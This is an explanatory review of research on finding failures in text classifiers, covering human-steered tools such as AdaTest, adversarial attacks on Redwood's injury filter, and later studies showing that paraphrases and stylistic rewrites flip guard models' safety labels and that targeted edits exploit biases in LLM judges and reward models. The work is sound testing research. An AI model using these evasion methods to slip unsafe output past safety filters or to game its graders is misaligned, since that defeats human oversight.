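In the closest later comparison, the fact-checking study, rules written by people scored higher than the program's. Thorne and colleagues scored each method by its "potency", the share of claims that the systems got wrong multiplied by the share of edited claims that were correctly formed and labelled. Their 61 handwritten rules scored 56.5% and the program's rules 36.2%. Unedited claims scored 43.5%, so by this measure the program's rules were worse than making no change, because so many of their edits were faulty.

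The handwritten rules also applied to many claims. They produced 21,348 new claims from 9,999 originals, since several rules could apply to the same claim. The rules that the program had generated from its larger sample produced 3,668. The researchers had built the handwritten rules around common sentence patterns, whereas the 2018 experts started from individual examples and had to guess which edits would work elsewhere.

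This result doesn't overturn the earlier one, because most of the handwritten rules changed the correct label and nobody seems to have reviewed the program's rules before applying them.

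## Tools that suggest tests while a person steers

In the 2018 experiment, the experts saw the program's rules only after the search had ended, so they could reject bad rules but not ask for more like the good ones. Some later tools involve the person during the search. The tool suggests a batch of tests, the person keeps the useful ones, and the tool bases its next batch on those choices.

According to Microsoft, whose researchers built a tool of this kind called AdaTest, neither people nor automatic searches test well alone. People can test any behaviour they can think of, but they are slow and their ideas vary a lot. Automatic searches are fast, but because they aren't given the right answers, they can check only narrow requirements, such as whether a small change in phrasing alters the classifier's answer.

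### How AdaTest works

*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes AdaTest as a loop between a person and a language model, GPT-3 in the paper. A test pairs a text with an expectation about the classifier's answer. For example, "I am a racial minority" should not be labeled negative. A test can also require two versions of a text to get the same label. The user sorts tests into topics, which work like folders.

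Each round has five steps:

1. The user opens a topic that contains a few tests, which may all pass.
2. AdaTest copies some of them, seven by default, into a prompt for GPT-3. It favours tests that the classifier fails or nearly fails, and tends to put these last, where they affect GPT-3's output most.
3. GPT-3 writes more tests of the same kind, typically 25 to 150, and AdaTest runs them all on the classifier.
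4. AdaTest ranks the new tests by how strongly the classifier favours the wrong answer.
5. The user reads the top few, accepts the valid ones and may sort them into narrower topics. The accepted tests can then go into the next prompt.

GPT-3 does not have to be accurate, as long as a fair share of the top-ranked tests are valid. The person rarely writes tests and reads only a small fraction of those GPT-3 produces.

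Ribeiro and Lundberg tried this on Microsoft's commercial sentiment classifier, starting with CheckList's tests about personal identity, which had found no failures of this type in commercial models. The first batch of suggestions included "I am a racial minority", which the classifier labelled negative. After a few rounds, they had many more neutral or positive statements that it labelled negative, such as "I am hard of hearing" and "I opened a homeless shelter once."

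The first batch also included "I am tired of being silenced", with "not negative" as the expected answer. The classifier correctly labeled it negative, so the user ignored the test. Checking the expected answers is essential because a wrong one makes a correct, confident classification look like a bad failure, which the ranking moves to the top of the list.

### From a passing test to a serious failure

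The loop can reach a failure that the user could not find directly. In one session, a participant accepted four suggested tests in turn, all negative remarks. The table shows the classifier's confidence that each was positive.

| Wording | Labelled positive? | Confidence in the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| "This is not good" | No | 0 |
| "I didn't think the pizza was any good" | No | 0.28 |
| "I didn't think the Thai escargot was good" | Yes | 0.6 |
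| "I didn't think the eggs were very good" | Yes | 0.94 |

The second wording still passed, so a tester who saw only labels would have had no reason to pursue it. But its score was closer to failing, and the next suggestions built on it. This is called hill climbing because each step starts from the highest point reached so far.

These four remarks differ in meaning because the food changes from pizza to escargot to eggs. The last one is a failure, but the sequence does not contain a flip in the sense used here. To find one, a tester would have to check that the classifier correctly labels a sentence with the same meaning as the last remark, such as "The eggs weren't very good".

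Yang and colleagues warn that hill climbing can also keep a search in one area. AdaTest's topics can help the user move the search elsewhere, because GPT-3 can write tests for an empty topic by imitating those in related ones, but the user still has to decide to switch topics.

The same tests can expose failures in more than one classifier. When Ribeiro and Lundberg ran their identity tests on Google's sentiment service, they found failures in most topics immediately. They found none at first in the immigration topic, but one round of suggestions produced "I am an immigrant myself", which Google's service labelled negative.

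### Experts with eight minutes a task

To measure the benefit, Ribeiro and Lundberg recruited ten people from industry and universities with a background in machine learning and language processing. Each completed eight tasks of eight minutes, using AdaTest for some and CheckList for others. The participants tested Microsoft's sentiment classifier and GPT-2, an early language model used here to suggest the next word of a sentence. For each task, they received a topic and four tests that the model passed, and tried to find as many failures as possible within the topic.

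The researchers randomised which tool came first. They also built a web interface for CheckList that matched AdaTest's and scored tests immediately, so a more convenient interface should not explain the result.

Participants found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as they did without it, not counting invalid tests and near-duplicates. The advantage held for every topic. A user found fewer failures with AdaTest in only one of 80 combinations of user and task, and the difference was a single test.

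The sentiment classifier had done well on these topics in the original CheckList study, failing 4% of cases in a test that included clearly positive statements and none in a test of negated positive ones. Participants still found that it labelled "Everything was freaking sensational" negative and "I couldn't wait to leave" positive.

Some failures depended on tiny details. The classifier was right about "I really liked this place" but labelled "I really like this place" neutral. The rule (is→was) from 2018 also altered the predicted sentiment by changing the tense. A tester could write the rule (liked→like) and count how often it changes the prediction across thousands of reviews, but the participants were only asked to find failures.

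Microsoft notes that such mistakes are obvious once seen but hard to find by hand, because they occur only with very specific phrasings. This helps explain why suggested tests are so useful. It also implies that at least some of the failures are narrow, so even a long list of them may affect few of the texts people actually write.

The short tasks probably suited AdaTest. A CheckList template takes time to write and is worthwhile when it generates hundreds of sentences, but the researchers did not count near-duplicates, and many of those sentences would be near-duplicates. CheckList might do better in two-hour sessions like those in its own user study.

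### Non-experts, and a tool that always came second

The larger, tenfold gain comes from tests by 24 people in the United States with no background in programming or data science. Half described themselves as progressive and half as conservative. They tested Perspective API, a service that scores comments for toxicity, by looking for acceptable political statements that it labelled toxic. Each person wrote statements for both political sides, role-playing the one they did not share.

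For each side, participants first spent five minutes with an interface that updated the prediction at every keystroke. They then spent ten minutes with AdaTest and found about ten times as many failures per minute.

Participants always used AdaTest second, so they could apply what they had just learned about the classifier. Ribeiro and Lundberg put a loose upper bound of 2.5 times on the effect of this practice, which is how much people improved with the live-feedback interface between their first topic and their second. The bound is probably too high, because by the second topic they had also used AdaTest for ten minutes. Even if practice explained the full 2.5 times, AdaTest would still have a fourfold advantage.

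Six more people judged whether they could see themselves posting the statements written for their own political side. They said yes twice as often when the writer belonged to that side as when the writer was only pretending to. A failure matters more if real users write the kind of text that causes it, and outsiders seem to be poor judges of what a group's members would write, even with a language model's help.

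Ribeiro and Lundberg also asked one bilingual person with no technical background to test two commercial systems. One translated English into Portuguese, and the person looked for mistakes in grammatical gender, such as a female doctor translated as male. The other marked people's names in text. The person spent 20 minutes on each system, split between AdaTest and live feedback.

| | Failures with AdaTest | Failures with live feedback |
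|---|---|---|
| Translation | 32 | 4 |
| Recognising people's names | 16 | 0 |

On the translation task, this person worked unaided and combined 15 subjects with 11 predicates, all about family members and professions, such as "My mom is a doctor". The failures found with AdaTest covered 30 subjects and 27 predicates, including "The woman with the red dress is my best friend". On the other task, AdaTest's suggestions showed that the system mistook companies, products and a dog for people. These differences are large, but they come from one person.

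### A team that had already looked

A team at a large software company was building a classifier to decide whether a sentence in an email or meeting note describes a task. The team had tested it with CheckList and used GPT-3 to write extra training examples. Two members then tried AdaTest for an hour and found many faults they had not known about. For example, they had never tested sentences like "While we wait for the manufacturer, let's build a slide deck". They also found false alarms of a kind they thought they had fixed, such as "John will wait for the decision".

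One of these discoveries looks like a wide failure. The team had checked that replacing one name with another did not change the label, but had not tried pronouns. Using AdaTest, they found that the classifier could treat "Karen will implement the feature" and "I will implement the feature" differently. People often write "I will" in meeting notes, so the fault could affect a lot of text, but Ribeiro and Lundberg do not report how many predictions it changed.

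The team had used GPT-3 before, so access to it cannot by itself explain the new faults they found. The ranking and repeated feedback probably helped. But there was no comparison group, and another hour with CheckList might have revealed some of the same faults.

### What AdaTest++ changed

AdaTest gives users little control over the tests its language model writes. It suggests more tests like the ones they accepted, but they cannot see what counts as similar or ask for something specific. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) tried to fix this with a new version, AdaTest++, described in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*. They first added a box for requests in plain English, a permanent display of the topics with counts of passed and failed tests, and a "Not sure" button for tests whose right answer is debatable.

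They then watched six researchers use this version to find failures in a sentiment classifier. All six had studied the social effects of algorithms for more than seven years. The researchers often started from what they already knew, asking for sarcastic film reviews or remembering that models tend to misread negation. When they found a failure, they guessed a general cause and tested the guess. One saw that the classifier labelled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" positive, and suspected it would misread any sentence with a happy first half and an unhappy second half.

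Rastogi and colleagues turned these habits into five requests that less experienced users could choose from a menu and complete. Users can ask for tests in a certain style on a certain subject, tests that contain a phrase, tests that fit a sentence with a gap, more tests like a selected few, or a list of subjects worth trying. The sentence with a gap works much like a CheckList template. When one expert wanted sentences that began "The employee gives their best effort but", the language model could supply the endings without a list of words.

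Next, six practitioners from a large technology company used the finished tool for half an hour each. Three tested a Microsoft sentiment classifier for bias against social groups, and three tested a question-answering bot built on GPT-3. Those testing the classifier saved an average of 27.6 failures each, and those testing the bot saved 19.6, or about 0.8 a minute overall. The tool's language model generated 80% of the failing tests for the classifier and 64% of those for the bot.

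This rate is within the 0.6 to 2 failures per minute that Rastogi and colleagues report for the original AdaTest, and above the 0.2 to 0.5 they report for CheckList. The earlier participants had an easier job because they received a specific topic and some tests to start from. No one used the original AdaTest on the same tasks, so it is unclear how much the changes helped.

In the recordings, people testing the bot began with their own experience, and one wrote arithmetic questions because a child's maths book was lying nearby. Later they took more ideas from surprising suggestions. The six users created 27 topics, only two of which overlapped, so a second or third tester would probably still find new things.

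Two users who suspected that the bot was bad at arithmetic did not save the questions it answered correctly, a mistake that tools of this kind may encourage. Without those questions, nobody can tell how often the bot gets arithmetic wrong. In the earlier example, the same mistake would be to record Rule A's 20 flips and discard the 270 valid edits that changed nothing.

The totals also depend on what people count as a failure. For example, users counted it as a failure when the bot named Radiohead as probably the best band, but a more lenient tester might have passed that answer.

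### Finding injuries that a classifier misses

Failures were much rarer in a study by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to filter the output of a program that continues stories. The classifier reads three sentences of a story and a proposed next sentence, and predicts whether the new sentence introduces an injury to a character. Paid contractors tried to write injuries that it would miss.

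The tool helped contractors edit a passage word by word. When they clicked on a word, the tool listed possible replacements and additions. A language model supplied words that fitted the sentence, and the tool sorted them by how much each one lowered the classifier's injury score. It also highlighted in yellow the words most likely to affect the score. Contractors could still type any edit they liked.

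In one successful passage, a character insists that nothing is wrong with their hand, and another replies, "It's your only one!" A reader understands that the other hand is gone, although the sentence doesn't mention a wound.

Ziegler and colleagues timed how long contractors took to find failures with and without the tool. They tested both the original classifier and a hardened version trained on failures from earlier attacks. The table gives the average minutes per failure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

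| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 20 (16 to 24) | 13 (12 to 14) |
| Hardened classifier | 44 (31 to 67) | 26 (24 to 29) |

The tool reduced the time per failure by 35% on the original classifier and 41% on the hardened one, so contractors found about 1.5 and 1.7 times as many failures per hour. The tool very probably helped, since the intervals do not overlap in either row. The size of the reduction on the hardened classifier is uncertain because the interval for unaided work is wide.

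These gains are much smaller than AdaTest's. One possible reason is that a contractor still had to think of an injury that a reader would recognise and the classifier would miss, and a list of substitute words helps only a little with that. AdaTest's language model, by contrast, writes whole sentences. The classifiers and tasks also differed, so the two results are weak evidence of which tool is better.

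Skill still affected what people found. The contractors tended to submit borderline or ambiguous injuries, especially against the hardened classifier. Researchers using the same tool produced more direct and severe ones, partly because they used different tactics. Measuring minutes per failure counts both kinds equally. The experiment also tested the word list and the highlighting together, so it does not show which of them saved the time.

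### A person and a tool against automatic grouping

The AdaTest and Redwood experiments compared people who had a tool with people who had less help. Neither included a fully automatic search, so we can't tell from them what a person's steering adds. The nearest evidence comes from image models. Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, built AdaVision, which applies the same loop to pictures. The user describes a kind of picture, such as "stop sign", and the tool fetches matches from a collection of five billion. After the user marks the model's mistakes, the tool fetches more pictures like the ones the model got wrong.

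Participants in a 40-person study found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision as with a version that searched only by description and did not adapt to their feedback. They used the two versions in random order.

Gao and colleagues then compared AdaVision with Domino, a program that sorts a model's errors into groups and writes a description of each. They took 30 descriptions from AdaVision sessions and 30 from each of two versions of Domino, then tested the model on new pictures that fitted each one. The model failed on 28.5% of the pictures matching the AdaVision descriptions, compared with 8.6% and 7.3% for the two versions of Domino. These averages leave out the many Domino descriptions that made no sense or did not mention the right object, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal".

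AdaVision's users could check a description against new pictures and refine it, which probably explains much of their advantage over Domino. But they could also search a collection of five billion pictures, while Domino worked only with the model's errors on a standard test set. A fully automatic program with the same access might have come closer to their results.

### Recent studies are more mixed

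The best recent result for assistance comes from software security. *Beyond Automation* (2026) compared 20 people who looked for security weaknesses with access to a large language model to 20 similar people who worked without one, matched in pairs. Those with the model found 9.4 serious weaknesses on average, compared with 4.1 for the others, and did better in 18 of the 20 pairs.

As a group, they also found more distinct weaknesses, 104 compared with 62. But the group without a model found some serious weaknesses that they did not. In the 2018 experiment, people working unaided also found some failures that the program had missed.

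Suggestions can also widen a search without producing more findings. In *Vipera*, Huang, Eslami and colleagues (2025) asked 24 people to look for bias and other faults in Stable Diffusion XL, which generates pictures from written prompts. Participants spent 15 minutes with each of three versions of a tool. The first was basic, the second had either AI suggestions or a diagram of the pictures' contents, and the third had both.

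With the suggestions, people tried more prompts and judged the pictures by more criteria, but they bookmarked fewer findings per prompt. The average fell from 1.2 with the basic version to 0.9 with suggestions and 0.8 with both features. Huang and colleagues think the suggestions may have led people to focus more on exploring and less on recording what they saw.

The order of the versions is another possible explanation. Everyone used the basic version first and the full one last, and a few participants said it was harder to find anything new after exploring the same model twice. The researchers kept the order fixed because people who started with the full version might have judged the basic one by what it lacked.

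The earlier study by Yang and colleagues supports the same conclusion and does not have this problem, because it balanced the order of its two conditions. Its topic suggestions did not help students find more failures, but both conditions already included AdaTest's test suggestions. Suggesting topics may therefore have a different effect from suggesting tests, at least in half-hour sessions.

Vipera also showed a risk in relying on the person as the final check. An AI labelled the pictures, and many participants noticed mistakes. Only about half tried to correct them, and many ended up trusting wrong labels. If AdaTest's users were equally passive about invalid suggestions, their lists would fill with false failures.

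In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how people use suggestions. They watched 11 professional testers of generative AI try to make a model give harmful answers. The testers worked by hand for ten minutes, then chose from a menu of risks and attack styles for another ten. They spent the last half hour with a tool that rewrites a prompt from the point of view of a character they invent.

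Participants valued the suggestions mostly as a source of ideas, and several used them when their own attempts had become repetitive. People who kept editing the tool's prompts had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who invented more characters had fewer (−0.68). Deng and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, because 11 people are too few to establish it. They also acknowledge that the study can't fairly compare working by hand with working with the tool, because the order was fixed.

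None of these three recent studies tested a text classifier, so most of the evidence on classifiers still comes from the work from 2022 and 2023.

### Failures per minute are not a flip rate

AdaTest's fivefold and tenfold gains aren't directly comparable to the three- to fivefold gap from 2018, because the AdaTest studies counted distinct failing tests per minute, while the 2018 figures are flip rates. Redwood used a third measure, the minutes needed to produce one failing text.

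An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. One tester uses suggestions and finds 20 failing sentences in eight minutes, each with a different cause. Another works by hand and finds four, all because the classifier handles "liked" correctly but not "like". If the second tester writes a rule that flips 30 of 1,000 correct predictions, the rule's flip rate is 3%. Nobody has turned the first tester's discoveries into rules and applied them to other texts, so their flip rate is unknown and could be higher than 3% or close to zero.

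Leaving out near-duplicates is a sensible way to stop people from inflating their totals with trivial variations, but it makes the two measures diverge further. Twenty similar sentences that all fail are good evidence of a pattern that affects many texts, yet a count of distinct failures includes only one or a few of them.

AdaTest makes some parts of manual search much easier, especially thinking of a test and trying variations on it. Users still have to work out what the failures they find have in common, write a rule and apply it to a body of ordinary text. To compare assisted search with the 2018 results, researchers would have to give people time for those steps and then count the flipped predictions.

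Of these studies, AdaVision comes closest to such a measurement with its test on new pictures. The 28.5% failure rate is similar to a rule's fragility because it measures how often the model fails when a description applies. It does not measure coverage, such as how often users submit a picture of a banana on a kitchen counter.

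## Searches run by language models on safety filters and automated judges

Many text classifiers now check or grade the output of other AI systems. A guard model labels a chatbot's prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. An LLM judge is a large language model that picks the better of two answers or scores a single answer. Both are far larger than the models in the 2018 study, but rewording the input can still change their output. Researchers have also begun to use language models to search for weak spots, with edits that a search-and-replace rule can't express.

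### Guard models still flip

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six open guard models: a smaller and a larger version each of Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma. These models score a reply from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), and the label changes at 0.5. In one example, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scored 0.98, but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" scored 0.41, so the guard model labelled this polite refusal unsafe.

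A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote replies to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset for research on hate speech. It then reworded each reply several times and judged which rewordings kept the meaning. The researchers discarded the rest and counted a reply as flipped if at least one remaining rewording received a different label from the original. The table groups the replies by their original score.

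| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Ambiguous | Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

These figures measure something different from the flip rates in the 2018 study. A reply counted as flipped if any of its rewordings changed the label, which raises the figure. If each of ten rewordings had an independent 5% chance of changing the label, about 40% of replies would count as flipped. The replies also had no reference labels, so some changes from unsafe to safe may have corrected false alarms.

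The bands probably hold very different numbers of replies. Pinneri and Louizos do not report the counts, but they can be partly inferred from the percentages. A rate of 0.06% requires at least about 1,500 replies, because one flip among fewer would give a higher rate. The rates for confidently unsafe replies fit much smaller groups, since 35.71% is 5 out of 14 and 53.12% is 17 out of 32, though multiples such as 10 out of 28 would also fit. If the smaller group had 14 replies, the true rate could plausibly be between 16% and 61%.

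The paper's average flip rate for Llama Guard 8B is 44.5%, but that is the plain mean of the rates in three bands, so a few unsafe replies count as much as all the safe ones. Grouped by label, 59% of the replies it had labelled unsafe flipped, compared with 0.5% of those it had labelled safe. If 22 of 1,500 replies had started out unsafe, the overall rate would be about 1.4%. The high rate on unsafe replies is still worrying, since a guard model is meant to catch them, but it needs to be tested on many more of them.

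### Were the paraphrases faithful?

The small model that checked the rewordings made many mistakes on a standard set of 1,379 sentence pairs. Of the pairs it accepted as equivalent, people had rated only 64% at 4 or more out of 5 for similarity. Accepting only its most confident answers raised that share to 92%, but the model then found fewer than 7% of the equivalent pairs. Pinneri and Louizos describe the confidence cut-off as optional.

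The share of bad paraphrases in their study was probably lower than 36%. Only about a quarter of the sentence pairs in the standard set were equivalent, while most rewordings that a model writes on request should be fairly close to the original. Some were still doubtful. When "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", Llama Guard's score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The new wording allows people with permission to enter, so a different score may be reasonable.

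Better evidence comes from a set of refusals that people wrote and checked by hand. Llama Guard 8B gave nearly all of them high average scores across many prompts. But for 12 of the 19 alternative wordings, the score on at least one prompt differed from the original refusal's by more than 0.9, which is always enough to cross the cut-off. Harmless rewordings can therefore still reverse this guard model's verdict, though the high averages suggest that this happens rarely.

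Changing the style of a reply had a much larger effect than ordinary paraphrasing. When the researchers had replies rewritten in styles such as legal language, Shakespearean English and pirate talk, between 6% and 49% of the confidently safe replies flipped, depending on the guard model. These failures would be rare in practice because few users write in such styles, but a search that only swaps words would miss them.

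### BiasScope: a search for tendencies

Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, searched for weaknesses of this broader kind in LLM judges. The program looks for biases, meaning tendencies to favour an answer for reasons unrelated to its quality, and describes each in a sentence. "Novelty bias", for example, is a tendency to overvalue new or unusual information. The search begins with seven biases that researchers already knew about:

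- **Length:** favouring longer (or sometimes shorter) answers.
- **Position:** favouring information in a particular place, such as the beginning or end.
- **Authority:** trusting an answer because it cites experts, institutions or studies.
- **Compassion fade:** treating the same answer differently when it carries a well-known model's name.
- **Fallacy oversight:** accepting a correct conclusion without noticing faulty reasoning.
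- **Sentiment:** favouring a positive or negative tone.
- **Refinement:** favouring an answer that comes with a claim that someone has improved it.

The program works with pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. A larger language model, called the teacher, does most of the work:

1. The teacher picks a known bias at random and rewrites the worse answer to trigger it, without correcting the answer.
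2. The judge compares the two answers and explains its choice.
3. When the judge picks the worse answer, the program asks it to explain its reasoning further, which tends to bring out more mistakes.
4. The teacher reads these explanations, names the biases that might lie behind them and merges those that are similar.
5. The teacher rewrites the wrong answers in a separate test set to trigger each new bias. If the judge makes more errors than it did on the original answers, the bias joins the list.

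The program repeats the loop up to four times. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-72B as the teacher and JudgeBench as the test set. JudgeBench has 620 pairs of answers to questions on general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. One answer in each pair is correct and the other contains a subtle mistake. The last column of the table averages the judge's errors over all the biases the program accepted for that judge.

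| Judge | Biases accepted | Errors on original answers | Errors after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48 | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| InternLM3-8B | 19 | 45.3% | 50.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 41 | 43.9% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27 | 43.4% | 48.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 | 41.7% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19 | 37.7% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 36.9% | 42.7% |

The average rise was 6.9 percentage points. It was largest in maths, at 11.1 points, where the judges had originally made the fewest mistakes. Several of the judges were already close to the 50% error rate of random guessing, which left little room for the rewrites to make them worse.

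The rise is also a net figure. Suppose a judge is right on 356 of 620 pairs, and a rewrite turns 60 of its correct choices into mistakes and 17 of its mistakes into correct choices. The judge makes 43 more errors, which raises its error rate by 6.9 percentage points, but its flip rate is 60 out of 356, or about 17%. Lai and colleagues report only the rise, so the actual flip rates could be well above 6.9%.

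### Any rise counts

BiasScope accepts a proposed bias after any increase in the judge's error rate. A bias that had no effect would still be accepted almost half the time, because chance raises the error rate about as often as it lowers it. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, BiasScope accepted "moral licensing" after the error rate rose from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three pairs. The judge's error rate on the unchanged answers varied between 36.6% and 37.1% from one round to the next.

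However, 12 of the 14 biases accepted for this judge had much larger effects, each raising its errors by at least 3.8 points, so the loose rule probably explains only a few of the findings. But Lai and colleagues measured these increases on the same pairs that the program had used to choose the biases, so the figures look somewhat better than they would on new text, as with the 2018 program's rules.

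The number of biases found is only a rough measure. The 14 for Qwen3-8B include length, which was already on the starting list, and count "educational value bias" and "educational bias" separately. The number also varies with the teacher model and the amount of data. With two other teacher models, the program found 19 and 9 biases in Llama 3.1 8B instead of 29. In another experiment, a single round found 12 biases in Mistral-7B with a quarter of the available data and 27 with all of it.

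Some descriptions contradict each other: for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the program accepted both a preference for simple explanations and a preference for complex ones. Each could be true for different questions, or almost any rewrite by the 72-billion-parameter teacher model may make a wrong answer more persuasive, whatever tendency it is meant to trigger. Lai and colleagues compared the rewrites with untouched answers. Comparing them with rewrites by the same teacher that target no tendency would help separate the effect of the tendency from the effect of rewriting.

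Length is the clearest example of an effect unrelated to the description. On another set of answer pairs, rewriting raised the errors of Llama and Mistral judges by about 21 points. When the researchers cut the rewritten answers to their original length, only 2.2 points of that increase remained. This probably understates the effect of the biases, because cutting an answer can remove its ending and make it look unfinished. Answers that the teacher had only lengthened did worse than the originals after they were cut, and the judges' errors fell by 2.5 points.

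The teacher could also accidentally correct a wrong answer, in which case the judge would be right to choose it. Another language model estimated that both answers in a pair reached the same result in 6.6% of the original pairs and 8.5% of the rewritten ones. If these estimates are accurate, accidental corrections could explain at most about 2 of the 6.9 points on average.

### Do the biases carry over to stronger judges?

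The judges that BiasScope searched have between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, because running the full search on commercial models was too expensive. Lai and colleagues instead used ten biases found in the smallest judge to build a harder test, JudgeBench-Pro. They made 6,200 rewritten pairs and kept the 1,341 on which Qwen3-32B chose the wrong answer in both orders. People then removed 163 pairs whose answers were equivalent.

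| Judge | Errors on JudgeBench | Errors on JudgeBench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.4% | 67.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 27.4% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4% | 47.5% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 11.9% | 20.4% |

The weaknesses evidently extend beyond very small models, but these figures exaggerate how large the weaknesses are. The researchers kept only pairs that had fooled a fairly strong judge, and some of those pairs were probably hard before the rewriting. A fairer comparison would also test each judge on the original versions of the same 1,178 pairs. Doubao's much lower error rate suggests that many of these edits fail against better judges. All five models are now more than a year old.

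### A search with stricter checks

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, ran a similar search with more safeguards. They looked for biases in a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training so that the chatbot learns to write higher-scoring ones. A bias in the reward model can therefore affect everything the chatbot writes. They tested Skywork-V2-8B, which led a major ranking of reward models at the time.

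A language model read sampled answers and their scores and suggested features that might raise the score. Another model made small edits to add or remove each feature. The program kept features that the reward model rewarded but a strong LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, penalised, then prompted for variations on the most promising ones.

Before accepting a feature, the researchers repeated the edits with three rewriting models and required a statistically significant effect, using a stricter threshold when there were more candidates. They also kept only features they considered undesirable. This left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics searched. On new prompts, only 10 of the 17 met a still stricter standard for both the reward model and the judge. Some of the other seven may be real but weak, but BiasScope's longer lists would probably shrink under a similar test.

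One confirmed bias was that the reward model gave higher scores to answers about politics when they had three spaces between words. The search began with a sampled answer that contained a typing error. The program first tried spelling mistakes and then repeated words, and the reward model correctly lowered the score for both. It then tried extra spaces, which raised the score. Few people would think of this edit, and a tester who started with spelling mistakes would probably have given up when the score fell.

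Another confirmed bias was that when the user asked about an event that never happened, the reward model preferred responses with an unsourced, invented-looking quotation from a named official. Other findings are more debatable, such as the listed bias towards suggesting a mental health professional to someone distressed by a conspiracy theory, which many people would consider good advice. Whether a feature counts as a fault can depend as much on the judge and the researchers as on the reward model.

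The effect of adding a list also depends on the topic. It raised the reward model's score by an average of 2.30 points in answers to requests for how-to guides, but made almost no difference (0.02) across a broad mixture of prompts. A developer could miss the preference by testing only the mixture, or overestimate how often it applies by testing only how-to guides. Rules such as (color→colour) have the same coverage problem.

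A plausible description can also fail when tested in both directions. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to explain why a reward model preferred one answer to another. They then added the feature it named to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. Only 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests. Explanations from models trained on the results of such tests still passed only 38% to 48% of the time. BiasScope only adds features, so it applies half of this check.

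### Some reward models barely react to rewording

Not every current model is fragile in the same way. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested two process reward models, which score each step of a piece of mathematical reasoning instead of only the final answer. When GPT-4o rephrased the solutions or made them wordier or shorter, the overall score changed by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the vast majority of cases.

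It is good that scores stay steady when the style changes, but this does not show that a model understands the reasoning. A model that ignores much of what it reads will also pass many rewording tests. The researchers also paired solutions with unrelated questions, which should have lowered the scores sharply. One model's scores typically fell by about 0.8, while the other's mostly stayed high.

The researchers also made general edits in the experiment rather than searching for the ones each model handled worst. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a targeted method that keeps paraphrasing both answers until a reward model reverses its preference, and gives examples where it succeeded. So even if ordinary rewording causes only a small average change, a model can still have large failures that only a search would find.

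Other reward models still have problems with style. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality ones and found continuing biases related to length, flattery and overconfidence, as well as preferences for the style of particular language models and for the order of answers. The process reward models may be steadier because mathematical solutions leave less room for style, but no experiment here compares the two types on the same text.

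### What plain-language descriptions add

A language model can follow a description such as "sounds more formal" and choose the words itself, whereas a word-pattern rule such as (movie→film) specifies the exact words to change. The search can therefore include changes to tone, structure and framing. It can also apply the same description to nearly any answer, even when the answers share no words, so coverage can be close to 100%.

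The tradeoff is that validity is harder to check when an edit is specified by a description instead of a fixed substitution. Someone can read (movie→film) and a few dozen examples and get a good idea of what the substitution does. With a description, each edit is different, and different rewriting models may interpret the description differently. Wang and colleagues therefore used three rewriters. When the results agree across rewriters, they are more likely due to the described feature than to one model's writing habits.

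Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *ProbeLLM* that ambiguous prompts and wrong reference answers in model-written tests can look like real failures. Their search for failures in question-answering models therefore uses only questions whose answers can be verified. This keeps the labels correct in factual tests, but it does not work for judging whether a paraphrase kept a reply's tone or whether a guard model should still consider the paraphrase safe.

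Changing only how an answer is framed avoids part of the problem. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how seven kinds of edit affected the scores that seven LLM judges gave to answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks. Four kinds left the answer unchanged and added a label, such as a note that 87% of reviewers had found it unhelpful. The other three changed the wording or added citations. Unfavourable edits lowered the average score by 0.36 to 0.94 on a scale from 1 to 10, with GPT-4.1 affected least. Favourable edits raised it by at most 0.24, even with kinds of praise that backfired left out of the average.

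The negative reviewer note had the largest effect on Llama 3.1 8B, lowering its scores by 1.56 points. A note saying that most reviewers had liked the answer also lowered them, by about half a point. The answer itself was unchanged, but that alone doesn't mean the judge should give it the same score. Reviewers' opinions could be useful evidence about an essay, though they should not change the mark for a correct calculation.

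### No comparison with human searchers

None of the three automatic searches (BiasScope, RewardExplainer and the one by Wang and colleagues) was compared with people looking for biases in the same models. People wrote refusals for the guard-model study and checked answer pairs for JudgeBench-Pro, but they did not compete with a program to find failures. So these studies can't show whether the large gap between experts and the algorithm in 2018 still exists.

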